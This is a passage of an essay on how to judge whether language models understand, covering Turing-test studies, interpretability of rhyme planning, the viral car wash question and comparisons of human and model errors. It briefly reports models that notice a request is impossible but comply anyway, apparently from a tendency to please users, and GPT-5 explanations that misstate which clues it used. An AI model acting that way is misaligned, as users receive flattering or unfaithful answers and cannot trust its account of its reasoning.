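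Watson's "Toronto" was an error of conclusion, since its engineers had deliberately given category names little weight. The answer about Dylan was at most an error of the same kind, because nobody has suggested that the software miscounted. We can learn something about a system's method from its errors of conclusion, as the engineers could from "Toronto". But even a good method produces such errors, as when a competent weather forecaster predicts rain on a day that turns out dry.

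Block also quotes Turing worrying that the game was unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing therefore treated success in the game as grounds for saying that a machine thinks, but did not treat failure as grounds for denying it.

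### What the judges miss

If judges cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, there may be no difference to find, or there may be one they missed. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) treats the Turing test as a problem of information processing to separate these possibilities. In the paper's terms, "encoding" is the information in a text about who wrote it, "readout" is a judge's use of that information, and "meta-readout" is the judge's ability to report which clues she used.

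They used eight short stories about topics such as deception, irony and misunderstanding, each ending with a question about what a character is thinking or doing. They paired a person's correct answer with a correct answer from GPT-4 or GPT-5, so that judges could not identify the machine by a misunderstanding of the story. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair, and the two models also acted as judges.

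A simple statistical model identified the source from 12 features of the text, including length, punctuation and typing errors, with about 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and about 93% for GPT-5. The judges did less well. In the table below, a score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a negative score is worse than guessing. The best possible score is about 2.6 because each pair received only a small number of judgments.

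| Judge | Machine in the pair | Asked to find the machine's answer | Asked to find the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whichever source it was looking for, which explains the negative score. People also relied on length, which helped them identify GPT-4's answers because those were longer than people's, but GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's. Dense punctuation was a better sign that GPT-5 had written an answer, and typing errors suggested that a person had.

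These clues reveal who wrote an answer but not whether the writer understood the story. GPT-5 could fail a Turing test because of its punctuation while getting every question right. The study therefore supports Turing's view that failing the test is weak evidence against a machine. It also shows that when a machine passes, the judges may have looked for the wrong things.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, also make the result depend on the judge. System B talks either to another copy of itself or to system A, which is imitating B. A passes if B correctly guesses which one it is talking to with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance. A might fail for a trivial reason, such as not knowing a password that every copy of B knows. Mitropolsky and colleagues also note that nobody can test whether two systems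 would respond alike in every situation, because there may be infinitely many. A real examiner therefore sees only a sample of their responses, whereas Block's argument concerns systems that match in everything they would ever say.

Asking a system how it reached its answer may not reliably show how it did so. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's explanations often included clues it had used but got their direction wrong. For example, its explanations described detail as a sign of a machine, although its choices treated detail as a sign of a person. People's explanations matched their choices better, though far from perfectly.

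### What looking inside can add

A language model could write a rhyming couplet in at least two ways. It might write the second line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so a reader could not tell which one the model had used.

Van Duijn and colleagues recount that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in 2025 in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for "features", which are patterns of internal activity that go with particular words or ideas. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

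A model may contain information that it does not use, so finding these features was not enough to show that the model was planning. The researchers therefore changed the features to see whether the model would write a different line. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". Changing the planned word also changed the words before it, which is hard to explain if the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line.

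van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, and the couplet illustrates all of them. The poem itself is evidence about behaviour. The active features are evidence about what information the model contains, and the changes to the second line are evidence that it uses this information. They consider the last kind the strongest and note that it is scarce. For the understanding of language in particular, it covers only a few narrow tasks.

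This scarcity has practical causes. Researchers need access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders work mostly on small models and can't easily check what a developer reports about its own. Researchers often read information from a model by training a small second program on its internal activity, but that program may learn to solve the task by itself. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the requests they tried. Internal evidence also depends on outputs, since the researchers knew they had changed the model's plan only because the poem changed.

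The rhyming experiment shows how to investigate Block's question of whether sensible replies come from something richer than a search through stored text. It cannot answer Searle's objection, because we can know that a model planned its rhyme without knowing whether it understood the poem. The man in Searle's room could follow rules to choose the character for "rabbit" before writing the rest of the line, and still not know that the poem was about an animal.

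## How much a single wrong answer can show

A mistake counts against understanding only if a system that understood would have been less likely to make it. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the mistake for a system that does not understand by its probability for one that does. A mistake with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, while one with a ratio of 100 nearly settles the question.

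### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose anyone who understands a subject gets 5% of a set of questions wrong, through slips and misreadings, and anyone who doesn't understand it gets 60% wrong. We think a system is as likely to understand the subject as not. We pick one question at random, and the system gets it wrong.

1. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12.
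2. The odds against understanding were 1 to 1, so they are now 12 to 1.
3. Odds of 12 to 1 against leave a chance of 1 in 13, or 7.7%, that the system understands.

A single error can therefore be strong evidence, but the result depends heavily on the 5% error rate for people who understand the subject. If they got 30% wrong, the ratio would be only 2, and the chance of understanding would be one in three. Schank in effect put their error rate at zero, which would make one error conclusive, when he wrote that no one from the 1960s would give Watson's answer about Dylan. But he didn't investigate how often people who know a song misread it.

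### Choosing the error from fifty answers

Now suppose a critic asks the same system 50 questions and publishes only the worst answer. Readers learn that the system made at least one mistake in 50 answers, which is much less informative than a mistake on a question picked at random.

If each answer is independent of the others, a system that understands will make at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A system that doesn't understand is practically certain to make one. The ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.08, and the chance that the system understands stays near 48%. The published answer is therefore almost no evidence about whether the system understands, even if it looks just as foolish as before.

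The critic could fix this by reporting the other 49 answers. A system that understands would get two or three of the 50 wrong on average, and one that doesn't would get about 30 wrong, so the total would leave little doubt. Three errors, even if one was very funny, would be overwhelming evidence of understanding.

Social media can have the same effect without anyone meaning to mislead. Chatbots answer an enormous number of questions every day, and people share the answers that make them laugh.

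A critic can also select the question. Someone who tries dozens of riddles and publishes the one that chatbots keep failing has found a real weakness, but has not shown how common such weaknesses are. Asking the same question again shows whether the failure was a fluke, but finding out whether it is typical requires a wider set of questions.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though he needed to have the car with him to wash it. His post about the answers drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

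Four failures out of four are better evidence than one, but each chatbot had answered only once. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) describes a larger test by Opper, a company that sells developers access to many models through a single service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On one try, 42 of the 53 models said walk. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 gave both answers. Opper has a commercial interest, since the post recommends its tools for making models more reliable, but anyone can download the models' answers.

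Repeating the test changed the results for individual models. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first test and wrong on all ten later tries. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. The overall success rate barely moved, from 11 out of 53 (21%) to 106 out of 530 (20%), although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse". One try per model was enough to estimate how the models did as a group, but not to tell which of them could answer the question.

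Some right answers came with bad reasons. Sonar first recommended driving, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. It repeated this argument in all ten later tries but concluded each time that the user should walk. Anyone who counted only right answers would have credited Sonar on the first test with noticing that the car had to be there.

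Some wrong answers mentioned the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then recommended walking.

### What ten tries can show

A model that gets 26% of questions wrong will still get a perfect score on about one in 20 ten-question tests. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. OpenAI's GPT-5 got seven out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%.

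By the same calculation, a model that failed all ten times could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, so Wunderlich goes too far in writing that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that were never right.

Finding out how often a system's first answer is wrong takes many first answers, each from a fresh conversation. Some people still defend testing each system only once. In *The Carwash Test*, the Substack writer chorrocks gave nine systems a version of the question, and roughly half of them failed. Its methodology page argues that we judge a colleague by what she says when asked, and that most software built on these models uses the first answer it gets. This is a good reason to care about first answers.

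### The 10,000 people

Opper also arranged for the company Rapidata to ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich, who had expected a higher share, ranks the two models that scored eight out of ten above the average person, but a model with a true success rate of 71.5% would score eight or more about 42% of the time.

The human figure also has problems. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* explains that Rapidata reaches people through mobile apps, where they can answer a question instead of watching an advertisement. Someone who wants to get back to a game has little reason to think hard about the question. The people also only had to press one of two buttons, while the models had to give a reason. Rapidata says it vets its respondents with questions whose answers it knows and keeps a running score for each person.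 Opper's post gives only the overall result, so we can't tell whether the more reliable respondents did better.

Careless clicking probably doesn't explain all the wrong answers. If everyone who read the question properly said drive and everyone else pressed a button at random, 57% of the 10,000 must have pressed at random, which seems a lot even for people avoiding an advertisement. Some people probably did fall for the question. Others may have found it odd, because a person who really asked it would normally have some reason to consider walking, such as having already left the car at the car wash.

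Suppose a system with no understanding always says "walk", and one with understanding says it 28.5% of the time, as these people did. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.285, or about 3.5. If the odds were even beforehand, one wrong answer leaves a 22% chance that the system understands, three times the figure in the invented example.

### Varying the distance

A model might recommend walking because it has missed the fact that the car must be there, or because it has given that fact too little weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated this with seven models that anyone can download and run. They did not have to ask the same question over and over, because they could read off the probability that each model gave to the words "walk" and "drive". They combined the two into a score:

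s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score above zero favours walking and a score below zero favours driving. At 2.3, "walk" is about ten times as probable as "drive".

The researchers placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a coffee shop, which it makes sense to walk to if it is close. If a model treated bringing the car as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be the same negative number at every distance.

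None of the models behaved like this. As the distance grew, the score for the car wash fell much as the score for the coffee shop did. The need for the car mostly lowered the whole curve. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance tested at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
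| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

All seven models took some account of the purpose of the trip, since it moved their scores towards driving, but in six of them the short distance outweighed it. The viral post could not have revealed this. GPT-OSS-20B still favoured walking when the car wash was two kilometres away, which is strange given that the purpose of the trip affected its scores.

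GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues give it little credit for this, because its curve has the same shape as the others and only starts lower. That seems a little harsh, since at 10 metres the model correctly favoured walking for coffee and driving for the car wash. But it also slightly favoured walking 10 metres to a tyre shop to replace a flat tyre. In Opper's test, which used different wording and asked for a reason, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten tries, so two reasonable tests gave nearly opposite results for it.

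### Taking away the reason to drive

A right answer can mislead too. A model that has learned to recommend driving whenever the answer is unclear will get the car wash question right, even if it doesn't account for the fact that the car has to be there to be washed. We can test for this habit by asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model with the habit would still recommend driving, while one that had accounted for why the car was needed would recommend walking.

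Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions on this principle. The questions in each pair differ by a small edit that removes an unstated requirement, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The researchers finalized the questions before testing any model, so they could not choose the ones that models got wrong. Their measure, "selectivity", is how often a model acts on the requirement when it applies minus how often it does so when it doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers "drive" scores 0.

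They tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. The table compares four of the models with the people who checked the questions.

| | Acted on the requirement when it applied | Acted on it when it did not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
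| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first in a test made up only of questions like the car wash one, but it came fourth on selectivity.

The models erred most often on questions where a person has to bring something along. The ten models averaged 73% correct on these, compared with at least 92% on every other kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

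The car wash question therefore exposed a real but narrow weakness. GPT-5.4 correctly answered every question about the other kinds of requirement, such as that the shop offers the service or that the tool can do the job. Anyone who concluded from the viral post that chatbots cannot spot unstated requirements would have been wrong about most of those requirements.

The people in this study missed a real requirement only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% for Rapidata's respondents. If their error rate is the right standard, a wrong answer counts about eight times as much against a model. But that rate makes them look better than they were, because the researchers kept only the questions on which these people mostly agreed. They were also trained and paid, and most had probably thought harder than someone answering a question to skip an advertisement. The error rate for an attentive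 person answering the car wash question is probably between the two.

An apparent error can also be a grading mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers and gave it the requirement from the original version of each question. It then marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong. Without that information, it graded every answer correctly.

### Changing the instructions

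The same model's score on the car wash question can vary widely with the instructions. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, or only an instruction to act as an expert adviser, the model was wrong every time. When Jo added facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was in the driveway, it was right 6 of 20 times.

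Jo then left out those facts and told the model to go through the situation, task, action and result in order, a job-interview method known as STAR. The model was right 17 times out of 20. It was right 19 times with both the method and the facts, and all 20 times with some further background about the trip.

How the model described the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 right answers under STAR alone, it described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described it as getting the person there.

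Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33 models that never gave the right answer in Opper's test. The STAR instructions contain nothing about cars, so the model could not have got the missing fact from them. This is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge it needed and often failed to use it.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), suggests that instructions can also reduce accuracy. Jo gave the STAR instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. That score is compatible with an error rate of at most about 3%, a much firmer result than ten out of ten. Jo then placed the same method inside the instructions of a program for coaching job candidates, which ran to more than 60 lines. The model was then right either 6 times out of 20 or not at all, depending on which candidate's background the instructions contained.

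Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which may have made the model answer before reasoning. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. If Jo is right, the coaching instructions imposed an auxiliary demand. But Jo did not test the long instructions with only those lines removed, so something else in them may have been responsible.

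Neither study included a question like the one about the gift card, so the STAR method might have helped the model notice what the task required, or it might have made the model recommend driving more often whatever the task was. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by about four percentage points. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success before answering, it became about five points more likely to apply a requirement that was absent. These models already caught most of the real requirements, so they had less room to improve than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the car wash question. Jo's account of the task statements still makes it likely that the STAR method did more than encourage driving.

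### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model may also detect that a plan cannot work and still provide it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,145 requests whose impossibility was hidden among numbers that invite calculation. Some involved carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. A model passed if it pointed out the impossibility and did not produce a plan.

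Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 8.8%. These figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote their requests with the help of a strong model and kept the ones that model failed, much as the critic in the invented example kept the worst of 50 answers. They say they built the test to expose weaknesses.

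The failed answers are more informative than the scores. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognized that the request was impossible but complied anyway. Such an answer is poor evidence that a model doesn't know what a slotted spoon is. It may be better evidence that the model tends to give users whatever they ask for.

Wu and colleagues took answers of this kind from four models and asked again, either pointing out the impossibility or asking about it without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers became correct. They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the misleading task suppresses it.

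The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers repeated the question only where the model had already shown some sign of noticing the problem, so it is not very surprising that the model could state the problem when asked. The four models worked through the impossible task without objecting in another 29% to 60% of their answers, depending on the model. The experiment does not show whether they had the relevant knowledge in those cases.

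### The newest models

The viral car wash question is no longer a good test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, researcher Marina Danilevsky says that models have now learned the answer. Her colleague Chris Hay adds that the failures mostly came from small models or from models with their "thinking" setting turned off. Opper's results only loosely fit Hay's explanation. The small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never was.

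Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, asked six models whether to walk or "take my car", and all six said to take it. The wording may have helped them by mentioning the car. GPT-5.4 was one of the six, yet it got fewer than half of the similar questions right in the July study. A model can evidently get the famous question right and still miss others with the same structure.

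Nobody seems to have published results on the car wash question for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. These models are much stronger than the ones in the studies and would very probably answer "drive". But a system that had only memorized the answer would also get it right, so a right answer is now almost no evidence of understanding. Answers to a new pair of questions about something else a person has to bring along, such as a bicycle with a broken chain, would be more informative.

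## How often people make the same errors

A foolish answer is weaker evidence that a machine doesn't understand if people often give the same answer, as the car wash poll showed. Schank cited no such poll for his claim about Dylan's songs, although sociologists had been asking listeners what songs were about since the 1960s.

### What listeners hear in a song

Barry McGuire's 1965 hit "Eve of Destruction" is a very blunt protest song. It complains that young men are old enough to kill but not to vote, and warns that nobody will be left to save if somebody pushes the button. Time's *Rock 'n' Roll* said that several million teenagers had got the message.

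R. Serge Denisoff and Mark Levine tested whether college students could interpret protest songs. Rice (1980) cites them in a research review, *The content of popular recordings*, for the finding that a majority of students in 1965 could interpret a very popular protest song. Rice also reports that only a moderate share of listeners could interpret protest songs completely correctly. Both statements can be true if many students understood part of the message. Teenagers did worse in a study by John Robinson and Paul Hirsch. They could not describe even the basic themes of Top 40 protest songs they said they had heard. Rice gives no percentages for these results.

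In a survey published in 1987, Lorraine Prinsky and Jill Rosenbaum asked 266 pupils at four schools in southern California to name their three favourite songs and describe each in about three sentences. The researchers were looking for sex, violence, drugs and satanism, because a parents' group had complained about these in rock lyrics. The pupils mentioned love more often than any other theme. Many did not know or understand the words of their favourite songs, and they seldom noticed symbols or metaphors.

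"Love" is a safe guess for what a pop song is about. Rice collects several counts of hit songs' themes, in which love was the theme of roughly 90% of hits in the first half of the century, 87% in a 1957 study and 67% by 1966. Someone who answered "love" for every hit of 1966 without hearing any of them would have been right about two times in three. A bored teenager and a program that counts words could therefore both reach Watson's answer by a shortcut and usually be right.

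People also understand lyrics differently at different ages. Greenfield, Bruzzone and colleagues (1987) studied how young people of different ages interpreted rock songs, including Bruce Springsteen's "Born in the U.S.A.," in *What is Rock Music Doing to the Minds of our Youth*. They found that listeners needed life experience to fill in what the words leave out. A child who knows the word "virgin" only from the Virgin Mary will take Madonna's "Like a Virgin" for a religious song. The child is in much the same position as the young man in Schank's post who had never heard of Dylan.

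Adults misread Springsteen too. The verses of "Born in the U.S.A." are about a man with nowhere to go, but the chorus sounds triumphant. Rauch, in *Bruce Springsteen and the Dramatic Monologue*, writes that many people thought Springsteen's message was patriotic, and that Ronald Reagan, campaigning in 1984, called it a "message of hope". People who heard only the chorus still understood half the song. In an interview quoted in WHYY's *What does ‘Born In The U.S.A.’ really mean*, Springsteen said that he put the pride and the hope into his choruses and the daily realities into the verses.

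Most of these listeners were young, and many were only half listening. In one survey that Rice cites, 50% of respondents listened closely to lyrics, though 93% gave them at least some attention. In another, more people preferred music with a strong beat than music with words they could follow. According to Newswise (1997), a book by Peter Christenson and Donald Roberts found that for many young people music is a background activity and the sound matters more than the words. Watson received only the words, so a fair comparison would require giving people printed lyrics and time to read them.

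These studies also provide only a limited defense of Watson. A teenager who can't say what "Eve of Destruction" is about may not have understood it, so her answer isn't evidence of how often people who do understand the song describe it badly. But she certainly understands English, so the studies are a good reply to a critic who infers that a system cannot understand language at all because it missed the point of a song.

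### Whether "love fades" was wrong

Dylan would not have given Schank's answer. Suwak's *Protest Songs* reports that Dylan introduced his first performance of "Blowin' in the Wind" by saying, "I don't write no protest songs." Brewminate's *I Feel Like I'm Fixin' to Die* reports that he also repeatedly claimed, "I sing all love songs," but it counts his songs of the period among the most influential protest songs in American history.

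Dylan's denials that he wrote protest songs are weak evidence. Singers have good reasons to avoid a label that tells audiences what to expect, and a song can be a protest song whatever its author calls it. "Masters of War," which wishes death on arms makers, is clearly one. Still, it would be odd to say that a system showed ignorance of Dylan because it agreed with his own description of his songs.

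The deeper problem is that there is no agreed way to decide what a body of songs is about. Rice warns that researchers who analyse lyrics tend to treat the most frequent category as the most important, which can distort the rare features that matter most. This may be what went wrong with Watson. A songwriter might write 300 love songs and a dozen protest songs and be remembered for the protest songs. Either "love" or "protest" could then be the right answer, depending on whether the question is what he usually wrote about or why people cared. In the advertisement, Watson speaks of Dylan's "major themes," which could mean either.

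Careful listeners also disagree about what songs mean. James Leming played three Top 40 hits to 58 academically gifted pupils aged 11 to 15. Adults who had heard the same songs thought they promoted values contrary to the community's. In two of the songs, more than a third of the pupils found socially desirable values that the adults had not found. There is no answer key to show which group misread the songs.

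Watson's answer was dull and left out what made Dylan important, but it is hard to call false, given his many love songs. Brown and Burton could work out a pupil's subtraction bug because everybody agrees what 52 − 17 is. Without that agreement, a critic cannot be sure there is an error to explain.

Current language models probably wouldn't leave out protest, but people have written so much about Dylan that this proves little. Unfamiliar writing makes a better test. Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak gave GPT-4 metaphors from Serbian poems in English translation, and judges who did not know a machine was involved rated its interpretations above those of college students. GPT-4's more fluent writing may have raised its ratings. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and critics who want to show that language models don't understand will probably need evidence from something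 other than metaphor.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two pupils can score 80% in an exam and get entirely different questions wrong. So to find out whether people and machines make the same mistakes, researchers have to compare their answers to each question, and the correct answers must not be in dispute.

One measure for this is called error consistency. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare people with networks that recognize pictures. It counts how often two subjects agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the agreement that their scores alone would produce:

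κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two pupils who each score 80%, the calculation goes as follows.

1. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The expected agreement is 0.68.
2. Suppose that they in fact agree on 84% of the questions.
3. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

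| Out of 100 questions | If mistakes are unrelated | If κ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first pupil right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second pupil right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The pupils share 12 mistakes, while their scores alone predict four. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same questions, and a κ of 0 that they shared only as many mistakes as their scores predict. Geirhos and colleagues found that people often made the same mistakes as other people, and networks the same mistakes as other networks, but that people and networks shared mistakes only slightly more than chance would predict.

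Two subjects can have a positive κ without thinking alike, because some questions are harder than others for everybody. Suppose two pupils always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right. Each scores 80% overall. Even if their mistakes on the hard half are independent, they will agree on 76% of all the questions, and κ will be 0.25. Knowing which wrong answer each subject gave helps, as with "membled" or the subtraction bugs, but not when a question has only two options, because everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer.

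### Soup on the table, stove on

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared people with 46 language models on everyday situations. Lupyan is the psychologist whose participants mistook 798 for an odd number. The researchers suspected that critics who accuse models of pattern matching overestimate how well people reason.

The researchers wrote 433 very short stories, each with a blank and two ways of filling it. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader chooses whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The right answer is north, because the painting hasn't moved and neither has Ali, who only turned. Some questions left out the outcome, as this one did, and others left out the cause. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the researchers had 142 participants, who had each answered 55 questions.

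People got 71% right on average, where guessing would get 50%. The table compares them with Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, on eight of the 11 categories. The model's score works like the one in the car wash study, except that a positive number here means the model favours the correct word.

| What the question was about | Example | People correct | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action that changes an object | Ali pours water into an empty cup | 92% | +15.7 |
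| An action that leaves an object unchanged | Ali fills the sink while an empty glass is on the table | 79% | +2.7 |
| An action that moves an object | Ali tilts one side of a seesaw down | 88% | +12.0 |
| An action that does not move an object | Ali, who is behind a statue, turns around | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front and behind, distant places | Ali is facing away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees | 75% | +4.5 |
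| Front and behind, nearby things | A painting is on Ali's left and Ali turns left | 67% | +1.3 |
| Compass directions, distant places | Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby things | A box is east of Ali and Ali turns around | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all combinations of category and question type, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a single category, the correlation was only moderate. Gemma resembled people more than the other models did, so 0.89 is a best case, but the other models tended to get the same questions wrong. Two simple measures of the wording's predictability did not explain the resemblance.

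A high correlation shows that people and Gemma did worse on the same kinds of question, but they could still fail at different rates. On compass questions about nearby things, people answered correctly more than half the time, while Gemma on average assigned the wrong word more than a thousand times the probability of the right one.

Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago makes a reader picture the outdoors, where compass directions are fixed, while a painting makes them picture a room. If so, people should do better with "in front of" and "behind" when the object is in a room. They did slightly worse, 67% against 75%, although Studdiford and Lupyan say the opposite in their discussion. It is therefore still unclear why Chicago is easier than a painting.

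If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table, the expected answer is "colder," but people and models often still say "warmer." People do know that soup on the table cools, since they correctly work out that the soup was on the table when told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder. Answers also depend on the food or drink. In another set of questions, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

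Guessing would get about half the answers right, so it can't explain a result below 1%. Bad reasoning doesn't easily explain it either. A speaker who mentions stew and then a stove usually means that somebody is about to heat the stew, since people rarely have a reason to mention an empty burner. Mentioning coffee and then a stove is a weaker hint, because coffee seldom goes on a stove. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their questions, which asked only which word was more likely, are somewhat ambiguous. People who answered "warmer" may have been filling in what the story left unsaid, as Schank's listener does on hearing about the sleeping pills. Filling in such gaps is as much a useful habit as a fault, and a model that gives the same answer shares it with them.

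### Whether people were paying attention

Online volunteers get bored, so the 71% might reflect carelessness. To check this, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people (49, according to the methods section) and later repeated questions that the participants had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time multiplied the odds of a wrong answer the second time by 3.84. Participants then wrote short explanations of their choices, and some defended the wrong answer.

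By Corder's standard these are systematic errors, not slips. The evidence is weaker because both attempts took place in one session, and someone who had guessed "south" half an hour earlier might remember it and repeat it to be consistent. But guessing would not produce the large differences between coffee and stew, or between a cup and a compass, so inattention explains at most a small part of the errors.

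The researchers also considered whether some participants had secretly used a chatbot, which would invalidate the comparison. They collected the main answers in January 2025, before software agents that could fill in surveys became common, and they found no separate cluster of participants who answered suspiciously like a model.

### The most accurate models were less like people

DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both far above the human average. Their answers resembled people's less than Gemma's did, though Gemma would have got 61%. According to Studdiford and Lupyan, the better models avoided mistakes that people often made.

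The difference in accuracy explains part of this. A person who scores 71% makes 29 mistakes in 100 questions, and a model that scores 90% makes ten. Even if the person made all ten of the model's mistakes, they would disagree on the other 19 questions, and κ could not rise above about 0.43. The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured each answer if they could run the model themselves, but for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 they recorded only whether the answer was right or wrong. A cruder measure tends to produce a weaker match.

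Even so, the finding matters for anyone who wants to excuse today's systems by pointing to human error. The strongest models of late 2026 are better than GPT-5.2, so they probably share even fewer of these mistakes with people. When such a model gets a simple question wrong, a critic can fairly ask whether people get it wrong too.

### Switching off parts of a model

Models and people might make the same mistakes for different reasons. Nobody can take a person's reasoning apart to check, but Studdiford and Lupyan could do this with the models by working on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another.

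1. They rewrote each question in six ways. Three of the changes affected the correct answer, such as replacing "north" with "south," and three did not, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.
2. They estimated how much the model's answer would shift if a head behaved as it did on a rewritten question while the rest of the model processed the original.
3. If a head responded more to changes like painting to mountain, they called it content-sensitive. If it responded more to changes like north to south, they called it abstraction-sensitive.
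4. They switched off more and more heads of each kind and, for comparison, heads that they picked at random.

When researchers switched off content-sensitive heads, Gemma quickly became less like people. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads made less difference than switching off random ones. The researchers found the same overall pattern in the 15 top models on their test. They concluded that models resemble people because the models match patterns in a story's content, even though they also contain information about its abstract structure.

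The experiment is much stronger evidence than outputs alone, but its result could have another explanation. Content-sensitive heads tend to come early in the network, where later stages depend on them, and switching them off also lowered the model's accuracy. A badly damaged model will resemble people less whatever the damaged parts used to do. The comparison with random heads cannot rule this out, because the researchers picked those heads from all the remaining ones, not from the same layers. But the effect on accuracy was statistically much weaker than the effect on resemblance to people, which suggests that general damage does not fully explain the result.

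The evidence for the claim about people is still indirect. It consists of the resemblance between their behaviour and that of language systems, and of older findings, such as the finding that people can apply a rule of logic in one setting but fail to apply it in another.

### The same effects with different mistakes

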